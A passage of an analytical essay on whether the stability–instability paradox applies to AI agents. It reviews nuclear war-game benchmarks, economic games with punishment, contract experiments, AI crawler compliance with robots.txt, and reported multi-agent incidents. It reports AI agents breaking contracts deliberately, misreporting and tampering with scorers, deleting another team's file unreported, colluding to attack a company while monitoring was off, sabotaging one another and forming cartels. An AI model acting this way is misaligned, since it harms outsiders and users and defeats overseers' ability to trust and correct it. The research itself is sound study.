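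The bigger difficulty for that question is that the evidence dates quickly. Payne expected newer models to replace the three in the tournament soon, and they have. Results for one model may also not hold for a related one. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test of newer models, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5's willingness to strike depended heavily on the nationality of the civilians it would kill, while Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern.

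### Single questions instead of long games

A much larger study asked models for one decision at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios written by experts in international relations. Each scenario offered five responses: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which nuclear-armed state the model was advising and asked every question five times, with the options in random order.

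The models chose nuclear use in under 2% of their answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. They chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was in both studies, and these results may seem hard to reconcile with its tactical nuclear use in 64% of its games in the other study.

Part of the gap arises because one study's rates are per game and the other's are per answer. Games in the tournament lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in roughly 27% of games that long, and at least one of two such players would do so in about 47%. The tournament's rates are still two to three times the first figure for each model and twice the second for each game. A long contest against a hostile opponent, under rules that reward escalation, probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

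The ceiling also differed between the two studies, lying between tactical strikes and all-out war in the tournament and between threatening to use nuclear weapons and using them in the benchmark. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences suggesting either a strategic or a tactical strike, only two of the eight models answered the two versions significantly differently. They take this as a sign that models hardly distinguish the two kinds of nuclear use. If so, the tournament's ceiling may be partly due to its escalation ladder, which spelled out nine nuclear steps before all-out war.

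The models' answers also often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The paradox assumes that an aggressor can judge what its victim will tolerate. That would be hard if the victim's answer to the same question varied, and this unpredictability might itself deter small offences.

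The benchmark cannot show whether small acts of aggression benefit the aggressor, because each scenario ends after one answer and no opponent replies. It also has no human answers for comparison. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent had nine models play a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. That game involves no mutual deterrence, so it is not direct evidence about the paradox.

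### Simulations of a war over Taiwan

Leo Keay, a doctoral researcher at King's College London, criticises the tournament as too abstract to reveal much about real crises. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Keay reports that escalation "often remains bounded" in simulations of more concrete conflicts. Countries tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a war, not when their survival was at stake, and usually in a limited way.

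*From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) simulates a war over Taiwan in 2030, with one model, GPT-5.1, controlling both sides in a hundred runs of each scenario. In the basic version, catastrophic escalation occurred in 2% of runs. The United States used nuclear weapons first in only about 5%, because of the danger of a wider nuclear war. China won 32% of runs and the United States won 21%. Keay and Peters call this "catastrophic stability". It illustrates how the paradox affects the victim of an attack, which is deterred from using nuclear weapons to defend itself.

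In a variant with more short-range nuclear weapons in the region, the United States won 35% of the runs and China 19%, and China's rate of nuclear first use fell from about 15% to 10%. This supports the idea that a victim with intermediate options is harder to exploit. But when the United States used these weapons early in the war, it won only about a quarter of the runs, and an all-out nuclear exchange occurred in 13.7%.

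These results are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Keay and Peters gave the model an analytical framework and data from a human exercise, and they ran the simulations partly to substantiate that framework. The same model decided what each side did and what happened as a result. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that this lets a model's wording shape both an actor's plans and the simulated facts, and lists escalation through the model's rulings on what happens as one way these games can go wrong. The Heritage Foundation published the figures and used them to argue for more American nuclear weapons in the region.

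A better test could start from the tournament, since Payne has put its code online. An experimenter could change the rules so that all-out war ruins both sides whenever either one launches, and stop awarding territory for choosing a higher rung. Conventional attacks could carry an accident risk of zero in some games and 5% in others. If the paradox holds, the players should attack less often when the risk is 5%. If their restraint is mostly a habit from training, the change should make little difference.

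## Experiments in which AI agents can punish one another

The players in Payne's war game could not see what their moves were worth, so it is hard to say which of their acts of aggression were small. Economic games avoid this problem because the experimenter tells the agents what they gain by cheating and what they lose by punishing a cheater, and can then compare their choices with these payoffs. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 put language models in games of this kind. None of them set out to test the stability–instability paradox, so the conditions it requires are scattered across the studies.

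### Cheating when nobody can punish it

The baseline is how much agents cheat without any sanction. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two, on four social dilemmas in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player gains by leaving the cost to others. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner nothing. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. With a single round and no enforcement, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time.

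*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had five agents play games of ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do and then chose its action. The rules did not penalise broken announcements. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in one game but did 62% of the time in another. In the Diner's Dilemma, where diners split the bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal, GPT-5.2 broke its word 97% of the time, and it had nearly always written in its private plan that it would.

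In that game, a lone Llama-4-Maverick agent earned 0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. The gap lasted all ten rounds. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap meal when the others promised to do the same, and the others then ordered the expensive one. If everyone had ordered the expensive meal, each would have earned 2.00, so the Llama agent could have earned more by retaliating.

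The game contained no severe threat, so neither disbelief in a threat nor fear of escalation explains this tolerance. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while the other models treated them as non-binding. Exploitation could persist in a market that mixes such models, whatever the system of punishment.

### Retaliation that costs nothing

Tewolde and colleagues also had the same two players meet repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and gave them a record of the last three rounds. The players then achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation. This rose to 99% in a simulated population where models that earned more became more common.

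In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a defector earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so the victim gains by punishing as long as the offender keeps defecting. The threat is also large enough to deter, because defecting gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round, and with an 80% chance of continuing, four more rounds follow on average. This game lacks the kind of sanction the paradox requires, one that hurts whoever imposes it.

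Another of the four games, the traveler's dilemma, allows both small and large offences. Two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Against a partner who names 5, a player earns 5 by matching and 6 by naming 4, which leaves the partner 3 worse off. Naming 2 leaves the partner with nothing but earns the offender only 4. The small offence is therefore tempting, but the largest would leave the offender worse off than matching even if nobody could punish it.

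GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had difficulty with this game and the public-goods game, defecting at high rates in the first round even when they were likely to meet the same partner again. However, the main scores combine all four games and do not distinguish slight from drastic undercutting.

### A contract with a last payment

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) used a much harsher sanction. In its main setting, a customer buys meals from a caterer over eleven weeks, paying in the six odd weeks and receiving deliveries in the five even ones. The customer starts with 200 dollars, can pay any whole number of dollars and tries to maximise the money it has left plus the value of the meals. The caterer tries to maximise profit. No court enforces the contract, and the two sides cannot communicate once it has begun.

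Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both roles under 180 contracts. Their partners were scripted programs. One kind always tried to honour the contract, and another did so until it observed a breach, then permanently stopped paying or delivering. A third gave nothing from the start. A caterer of the second kind stops delivering after any underpayment, however small. This sanction works like the permanent removal in the threshold model, except that the program applies it without taking into account what it loses by doing so.

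Against this caterer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90.0% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the meals. It ended with an average of 366 in money and meals, compared with 344 for a customer scripted to pay as agreed.

The timing suggests that this happened because the caterer's threat had expired, rather than because a severe threat failed to stop exploitation. The last delivery is in week 10 and the last payment is in week 11, when the caterer has nothing left to withhold.

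The payment record supports this explanation. While the caterer was still honouring the contract, GPT-5.6 Sol made 83% of its payments in full, almost exactly five out of six. Its rate of first breaches against the caterer that never retaliated was 87.2%, so having a punisher as a partner made hardly any difference, as one would expect if most breaches came when neither caterer could respond. The models could also have taken a dollar off every payment, which the caterer that never retaliated would have accepted. A model that did this would have made almost no payments in full, but the three models met their obligations to that caterer in 82% to 94% of payment weeks.

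The comparison between the two caterers is weaker than it looks because the model's instructions covered the contract, the schedule and its own aims, but not how its partner would respond to a breach. Unless the contract made this clear, the model could not tell which caterer it was dealing with until it had cheated.

The caterer's role provides another check, since the customer can refuse to make the payment due after the caterer's last delivery. Sajja and colleagues used a model to classify each first breach as deliberate, a planning failure or a misreading of the contract, based on the players' reasoning. The table's estimates of deliberate breaches apply the deliberate share of the classified cases to all first breaches. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure as customer is the least certain, because 63 of its 162 breaches had no usable reasoning.

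| Model | First breaches as customer | Deliberate (estimate) | First breaches as caterer | Deliberate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% of games | 24% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 43% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 85% | 29% | 14% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini deliberately broke far fewer contracts in the role where the partner could still punish them, while Claude Opus 5 broke more. In one game as the caterer, Claude delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then deliberately stopped because losing those payments was cheaper than cooking. The customer could still withhold the payments, but by then they were too small to deter it. The two roles also differ in other ways, since only the caterer has to deal with changing prices, spoiled ingredients and short deliveries.

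Sajja and colleagues then told the models that the game was repeated and that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they breached. The rate of first breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% with either this reminder or a plain instruction not to breach first. The drop is consistent with the models having exploited the end of the game, because the reminder implied that more contracts could follow the last payment. But the plain instruction also had a large effect, so the models may have treated the reminder as a hint about how the experimenters wanted them to behave.

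The threat of losing future contracts would deter even a fairly impatient customer. A customer gets 344 from a contract it honours and 200 if there is no trade. Keeping the last payment adds about 22, for a total of about 366. If a breach ended the relationship, the customer would do better to pay as long as it gave the next contract at least 22 / (366 − 200), or about 0.13, of the weight it gave the current one.

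A caterer with no other customers would do better to accept the loss and sign again than to carry out that threat. It earns about 49 from a contract when both sides comply, and still earns 27 if it loses 22 of that. In a repeated version of this game, the threshold model therefore predicts that the caterer will tolerate a missing last payment every time. The experiment did not test whether a language model would do so, because its punishers were programs that stopped no matter how much they lost.

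The models usually stopped cooperating when they were the victims. When a partner gave nothing from the start, they stopped in 89.5% to 100% of the games where they had the chance. Claude Opus 5 was slow to stop. As caterer, it lost an average of 19.6 before it stopped serving a customer that had never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

Giving nothing is the largest possible offence, so this shows little about how the models respond to small ones. In about five of the 180 contracts, a caterer that was trying to comply failed to deliver what it owed, and none of the three models made another payment in full. This suggests little tolerance for lesser failures, but five games are very few, and some of the failures may have come so late that the models would have withheld the last payment anyway.

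### A threat to empty the lake

Carrying out a threat to destroy a shared resource harms the side that made it, as nuclear retaliation does. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) had four agents share a resource, such as a stock of fish, for up to twelve rounds. In each round the agents negotiated and then decided how much to take. One of the four followed a plan that another model had written in advance and adjusted as the game went on. The plans covered six kinds of uncooperative behaviour, including punishment and threats.

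Under the top-ranked punishment plan, the agent never takes more than 8 units a round and warns the others that if anyone does, it will take 40 units in every remaining round. The plan schedules six rounds of warnings, assumes that another agent will then have taken 15 units, and schedules punishment from round 7 to round 12, the last round. No agent had been observed committing this violation.

The plan is a poor model of deterrence. Its author expected the punisher to collect 282 units, 240 of them during the six rounds of punishment. In fully cooperative games with GPT-4.1-mini, each agent collected 120 over all twelve rounds. By that forecast, the punisher gains from the offence it claims to be preventing. The cooperative agents averaged 10 units a round without ever exceeding the sustainable level, so normal fishing would have triggered the penalty. The penalty is also the same whether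 another agent takes 9 units or 25.

With GPT-4.1-mini, the resource lasted all twelve rounds in every cooperative game. With one uncooperative agent, it lasted an average of 5.2 rounds across six kinds of uncooperative behaviour, including punishment, and the reported survival rate was zero. Kulshreshtha and colleagues call punishment the most stable of the six because it begins only when another agent exceeds the limit, although they also report that survival was longest with lying.

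The threat of a 40-unit punishment did not preserve the resource. But the other three agents were not planning to cheat, and four cooperative agents preserved the resource without any threats. To test whether the threat deterred anyone, the experimenters would have needed to include a greedy agent and run games with and without a punisher watching it.

In another of the six plans, an exploiter announces that it will take 25 units every month, and that it will take everything if anyone opposes it. The fear-based explanation of the paradox predicts that the others will tolerate the monthly catch. Kulshreshtha and colleagues score each game from 0 to 100, combining survival, catches, equality and overuse. When one agent made this threat, the score fell from 100 to 20 in the fishing game, and by about 85% in two similar games about grazing and pollution. The combined score does not show whether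 the others gave in and the exploiter's catch exhausted the stock, or they resisted and it carried out its threat.

### Fines that agents can choose

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), agents chose the size of both the offence and the punishment. Four agents each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decided how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so an agent lost 0.6 tokens for each one it contributed, while the group received 1.6. In one version, agents could then give each of the other three up to 10 punishment points. Each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

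When people play this game, the chance to punish raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. Teo tested six sizes of an older open model, Qwen 2.5, and found that contributions fell slightly at every size.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change in punishment received per extra token contributed |
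|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

The last column shows whom the agents punished. At three of the six model sizes, they punished the more generous members harder. If the figures count all the punishment points a member received, a member who gave 20 tokens instead of 10 would receive about six more points and lose nearly 19 more tokens with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Teo treats this pattern as unsettled because it changed with the wording of the instructions.

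Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more. On the same reading, each token withheld saved the offender 0.6 and brought an average fine of 0.75. The penalty was mild, grew with the offence and slightly exceeded the gain, yet contributions did not rise.

These models may not have been able to respond to incentives within a game. Teo found that their contributions stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, whereas people's decline, and that telling the largest model it was in the final round almost never made it contribute less. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, kept its last payment in most games. Teo also cites a benchmark of twenty-five models, many more capable than Qwen 2.5, that defected in the last round. Results from the smaller models are therefore a poor guide to current agents.

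The agents also did not retaliate between rounds. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12. However, the punishment prompt that Teo prints lists what each member contributed in the current round but contains no record of earlier fines, and it states that targets will not learn who punished them. An agent cannot retaliate for a fine it cannot see, so this result does not show that language models are unwilling to retaliate.

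Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, varied the severity of punishment. Eight agents running Llama 3 70B played ten rounds of the Diner's Dilemma in two groups of four. Each agent had instructions to follow one of four strategies. Some agents always ordered the budget meal and punished anyone who did not. Moralists did the same and also punished agents who failed to punish. Easy-going agents ordered the budget meal and punished nobody. Reluctant cooperators ordered the premium meal until someone punished them and cooperated from then on.

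After each round, an agent compared its score with that of a randomly chosen agent and might copy the other's strategy. The probability of copying was 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the other agent's lead. An agent 3 points behind had about a 95% chance of copying.

The punisher lost 1 point and the target lost 3 in one version of the experiment and 6 in another. In a third version, the experimenters gave no figures and left the losses up to the model. They ran each version with two starting mixes of strategies. Reluctant cooperators took over both populations when the experimenters gave no figures, but disappeared from both when the target lost 3 or 6 points.

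This is some evidence that punishment stops cheating from spreading only if it is severe enough, but most of the result follows from the design. The instructions told the agents whom to punish, and the model followed them without error. The formula then spread whichever strategy scored best. There was only one run of each version with each mix. The game offered only two meals, so an agent could not cheat a little.

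### What the threshold model predicts

To test whether thefts cluster just below a victim's tolerance threshold, an experimenter needs offences of many sizes and victims who lose something by punishing. Customers in the contracting study could underpay by any number of dollars, but the main results give the number of breaches, not their sizes. Teo's agents could contribute any number of tokens, but a straight line fitted to their punishments cannot reveal a threshold at which punishment begins. Most relevantly, the models acting as customers mostly paid in full until the end, but a partner that stops cooperating after any breach has a threshold of zero, so no underpayment could fall below it.

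The prediction that thefts grow with the cost of using the sanction remains untested, because none of the six studies varied that cost on its own. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues held it at 1 point, and Teo held it at 1 token for each point of punishment.

Raising the offender's loss should reduce theft only if punishment is automatic. Punishment was nearly automatic in the Diner's Dilemma society because the punishers' instructions told them what to do. Raising the target's loss from 3 to 6 made no visible difference, but a loss of 3 had already eliminated the defectors, so a harsher penalty could not reduce defection further.

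Sajja and colleagues also varied the remedy. Under some contracts, a caterer's shortfall ended the arrangement. Under others, the customer could deduct the value of the missing meals from its next payment, or the caterer could make up the shortfall at its next delivery. The models broke contracts about as often in each case. These clauses cover only the caterer's failures, not a customer that withholds the last payment.

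Tewolde and colleagues tested the effect of patience by raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90%, and found that it made little difference to cooperation between the same two players. In their prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent retaliation is enough to deter cheating whenever that chance is at least 50%, so cooperation is possible in theory throughout this range. Patience should reduce small thefts only where punishers lose a fixed amount by punishing, which they did not in this experiment.

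The least accurate prediction was that reputation would have the largest effect. When Tewolde and colleagues gave players a new partner each round and showed them that partner's past behaviour, the players achieved only 32% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 59% when they met the same partner repeatedly. The figure fell to 23% when players also saw whom the partner had previously played, although in theory this information helps them tell a cheat from someone punishing a cheat. In their reasoning, players in these games often mentioned uncertainty about what others intended.

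The prediction concerns a victim that keeps its forty-nine partners while they watch how it treats one offender. No agent in this experiment had a lasting relationship to protect, so the result does not refute the prediction. But the result does suggest that a public record alone may not make language models behave as the theory expects. If so, a victim would gain less by punishing a small theft in front of others, and the amount of theft it tolerates would stay closer to the limit for a private relationship.

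Binding agreements worked better. The models captured 70% of the possible gain when they could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knew, and 80% with contracts that automatically moved points between players according to what each did. On a scale where 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under these contracts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" here. An enforceable contract can prevent theft and still leave one side with most of the gains, because the agents also have to agree on its terms.

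## Minor offences and sanctions among deployed AI agents

In economic games, agents can punish one another because the experimenters wrote that option into the rules. Most deployed agents lack it. The power to shut an agent out usually belongs to a company, either the one that runs the agent or the one whose service it uses, and the agent can do little in return.

### The sanctions that agents face

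A deployed agent normally needs an account, a key for each service it calls, and permission to read or change files. Whoever grants these can also restrict or revoke them.

| Sanction | Who usually imposes it | What the punisher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit (slower or fewer requests) | The service the agent calls | Almost nothing |
| Loss of tools or permissions | The agent's operator | Some of the agent's usefulness |
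| Suspension for a fixed time | The platform | Fees for that period |
| Permanent account ban | The platform | All future fees from that customer |
| Shutdown | The agent's operator | The agent's work, until a replacement is running |

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes a similar list of sanctions for agents that collude. It adds a step below suspension, in which the platform lets the agent keep working but bars it from the most valuable transactions and monitors it more closely. The paper recommends these sanctions but does not report how often platforms use them.

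A platform loses almost nothing by slowing an agent down, so the threshold model predicts that the platform will tolerate very little of the behaviour it notices and objects to. The stability–instability paradox requires mutual deterrence, which is rare among agents today.

### Why a threat may not work on an agent

Pakistan's president remained in office after the crisis of 2002 and could learn from it, but an agent that keeps no memory between sessions cannot learn from an earlier suspension. It can respond only to a threat that its instructions mention or that its training has prepared it for. Otherwise it is like a player in the last round of a repeated game, where future losses no longer sustain cooperation. A threat might still deter an agent that cares about its operator's later business, provided somebody tells it how a ban would harm that business.

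Copying can weaken a permanent ban, because an operator can run the same agent on a new account. Suppose a trading agent gains 0.2 a round by padding a bill, and the platform has a 1% chance each round of catching it and permanently banning the account. If the account's future trade is worth 190, the expected loss is 1.9 a round, which is more than the agent gains. If the operator can replace the account for 2, the ban works like a small fee, and the expected loss is only 0.02 a round, a tenth of the gain.

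Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can make a tiny change to a sanctioned agent and redeploy it with a clean record. Nobody has settled how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one. A platform could avoid the question by banning the underlying model, but that would also punish every other company whose agents run on it.

A sanction may also do the agent no harm separate from the harm to its operator. A ban deters if the company behind the agent notices it, minds it and can work out what to fix. Working out what to fix may be difficult because, as Idowu and colleagues note, investigators can rarely trace a bad outcome to a particular part of a model or its training. Still, a company that keeps losing accounts has good reason to replace the agent. A company also has a memory and a budget, so it resembles the states of nuclear theory more than its agents do.

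Punishment can also change an agent without deterring it. It can alter what the agent learns, so the agent does not have to believe a threat. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to collude on high prices. When the experimenters subtracted a penalty from the learning signal of any algorithm that priced above the market average, collusion fell, approaching zero as the penalty grew.

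### Web crawlers that ignore publishers' instructions

The best-measured minor offences by deployed AI systems are those of programs that read websites. These include crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for training or for a search index, and fetchers, which load a page because a user has asked an AI assistant a question. Since 1994, websites have been able to post a text file called robots.txt that lists which programs may read which pages. Compliance is voluntary, and *terms.txt* (2026) describes the file as a declaration with no means of enforcement.

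One unwanted visit costs a publisher very little, but publishers complain that AI companies read a great many pages and send few readers back. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites. Google's search crawler read about 14 pages for every visitor it sent, OpenAI's crawler 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

Researchers disagree about how well AI crawlers obey robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found major AI crawlers generally respected the file and another that found only moderate compliance, partly because some bots pretend to be others. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studying 130 self-identified bots on 36 university websites over 40 days. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of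 the file for two weeks each. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

None of the three versions carried a penalty, so a simpler reading than failed deterrence is that bots obey a rule when it interferes little with what they do, and a ban on reading pages interferes more than a request to slow down.

The most recent measurements come from *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked AI search services about pages on two websites they controlled and logged every request that arrived between September and November 2026. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests, while OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers never requested the file. xAI's fetcher also presented itself as an ordinary web browser and used addresses on more than a thousand networks. It sent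 a median of six requests per question, compared with one for each of the other two. When a page redirected in an endless loop, xAI's fetcher followed 57 to 77 redirects before stopping. None of the services, including Anthropic's, waited when the server told them how long to wait before trying again.

Both test sites allowed every crawler to read every page, so these results do not show a service breaking a ban. A fetcher that never reads robots.txt can hardly obey it, though its vendor might get the rules from another of its crawlers. OpenAI also disputes that there is an offence, stating that robots.txt may not apply to a fetch that a person initiated. A person reading the same page in a browser would not consult the file either.

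Skipping robots.txt is probably a company policy written into the fetcher's code, rather than a decision that a language model makes on each visit. The three vendors behaved differently towards the same two websites, which had the same powers over each of them. Differences in policy explain this better than differences in how much the vendors feared publishers.

### Blocking and suing

Publishers have two heavy responses. They can refuse to serve the crawler at all, or they can go to court.

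Many more sites ask crawlers to stay away than can keep them out. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, reports in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (September 2026) that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites are closed to crawlers that obey robots.txt. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let in all ten test bots used by DataDome, which sells protection against bots. Both companies have a commercial interest and their samples differ, so the gap between the two figures is only a rough guide.

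Blocking can hurt the publisher as well, as the paradox requires. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare says small sites must either allow AI training or risk people no longer finding them. The threshold model then predicts that publishers will block the crawlers they can do without and tolerate the others. This fits the finding in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers such as Google's. But Google's crawler also gives publishers more in return, so they may have less to complain about.

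Many publishers may not have deliberately chosen whether to block AI crawlers, and one that tolerates a crawler for years may only have left a setting unchanged. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that website software or search-optimisation tools generate at least a tenth of robots.txt files. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 websites with four browser configurations and found that whether a site blocked the visit depended on its infrastructure provider, not its popularity rank.

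Lawsuits are slower and less certain. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a retailer that won a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until trial, against a shopping agent that operated inside its users' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to identify the agent as an AI agent to the websites it visited. In August 2026 a federal appeals court vacated the order. That did not settle the underlying case, but other companies may now find the threat of a quick injunction less convincing. If the paradox holds here, we would expect more agents to conceal their identity after the ruling than before, especially on sites that have no easier way to stop them.

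Even then, the crawler case would only partly resemble the nuclear one. The publisher would hurt itself by carrying out its threat to block the crawler, but the AI company's only ruinous threat in return is to leave the publisher out of its answers, which blocking would largely do anyway.

### Incidents involving groups of agents

The best-known recent incidents do not resemble petty exploitation either. Anderson reviews three of them in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have worked separately on a cybersecurity test coordinated an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. During a British safety test, Anthropic agents pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. In the third incident, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, human hackers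 used a team of Claude agents for espionage.

In each case the harm was potentially serious and fell on outsiders, while the agents cooperated with one another. The Hugging Face attack involved roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). There is no public evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. Fear of a severe sanction probably does not explain that silence, since OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring for the test. Anderson suggests that agents which found the group were probably already looking for ways to cheat. They may also have followed one another's example, as agents did in the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026).

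Anderson also describes a test that comes closer to exploitation between agents. In a simulated market called Vending Bench Arena, Claude agents running businesses lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared from a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic left that training out.

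In the other test, Anthropic gave several Claude agents conflicting goals in a shared codebase. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage. Although they could seriously damage one another, they went straight to the severe sanction rather than limiting themselves to small thefts. However, an agent that had been shut down may have been unable to strike back, and the paradox applies only when agents can retaliate after an attack.

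Most reported misbehaviour by AI agents is mild. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people may be more likely to post about a deleted database than a clumsy edit, so minor incidents may be even more common than these figures suggest. However, small mistakes outnumber disasters in most kinds of work, whether or not there is a severe threat. The injured party is also typically the agent's own user, who can easily switch the agent off.

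### Cheating when no rival is present

The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal's definition of cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

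| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are averages over 25 scenarios, so a model could score 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The true rates may also be higher, because an automated monitor can miss cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, treats its own measurements of cheating as lower bounds for this reason.

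The agents in these tests had no rival that could retaliate, so the stability–instability paradox is not needed to explain their cheating. The worst model cheated almost eighty times as often as the best on the same tasks. This gap matters for studies of real markets, because if the companies on a trading platform switched models during a study, petty cheating could rise or fall sharply even though every sanction stayed the same.

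### Other reasons to tolerate an offence

A victim may let a small offence pass because it fears a severe sanction, but there are other possible explanations. It may not have noticed the offence, the loss may be smaller than the trouble of complaining, or the loss may fall on an organisation in which nobody has the job of dealing with it. The crawler case offers examples of all three. A publisher cannot easily spot a fetcher that looks like a browser, one page read is worth almost nothing, and a default setting may have determined the publisher's response years ago.

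The operator of a trading platform could tell these explanations apart by planting small overcharges and changing one condition at a time.

| Explanation | What the operator changes | What should happen if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Poor detection | Flags the overcharge to the victim | Complaints rise sharply |
| Small stakes | Makes the overcharge larger | Complaints begin once the loss exceeds the effort of complaining |
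| No one responsible | Names one agent or employee to handle disputes | Complaints rise, though the loss is the same |
| Fear of a severe sanction | Promises never to suspend a victim that complains | Complaints rise, most of all where suspension was likely before |

Suppose victims complain about 10% of planted overcharges, and about 60% when the platform flags them. If promising not to suspend the victim raises the rate for flagged overcharges to 65%, victims tolerate overcharges mostly because they do not notice them, and only a little out of fear. If the promise raises it to 95%, fear was keeping more than a third of the informed victims from complaining. The operator has to test for fear among victims it has informed, because a victim that has not noticed an overcharge cannot be afraid to report it.

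Complaints cannot reveal whether an agent disbelieves the threat of a permanent ban, because disbelief is a property of the offender. The test is still to vary the likelihood of a ban and count the overcharges. On a working platform, the operator would also need to record which model each agent runs, whether the agent can remember earlier sanctions, and how cheaply its owner can open another account. An agent that ignores the threat may have judged that the platform will not carry it out, or it may not remember the last ban.

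## Graduated sanctions as a remedy

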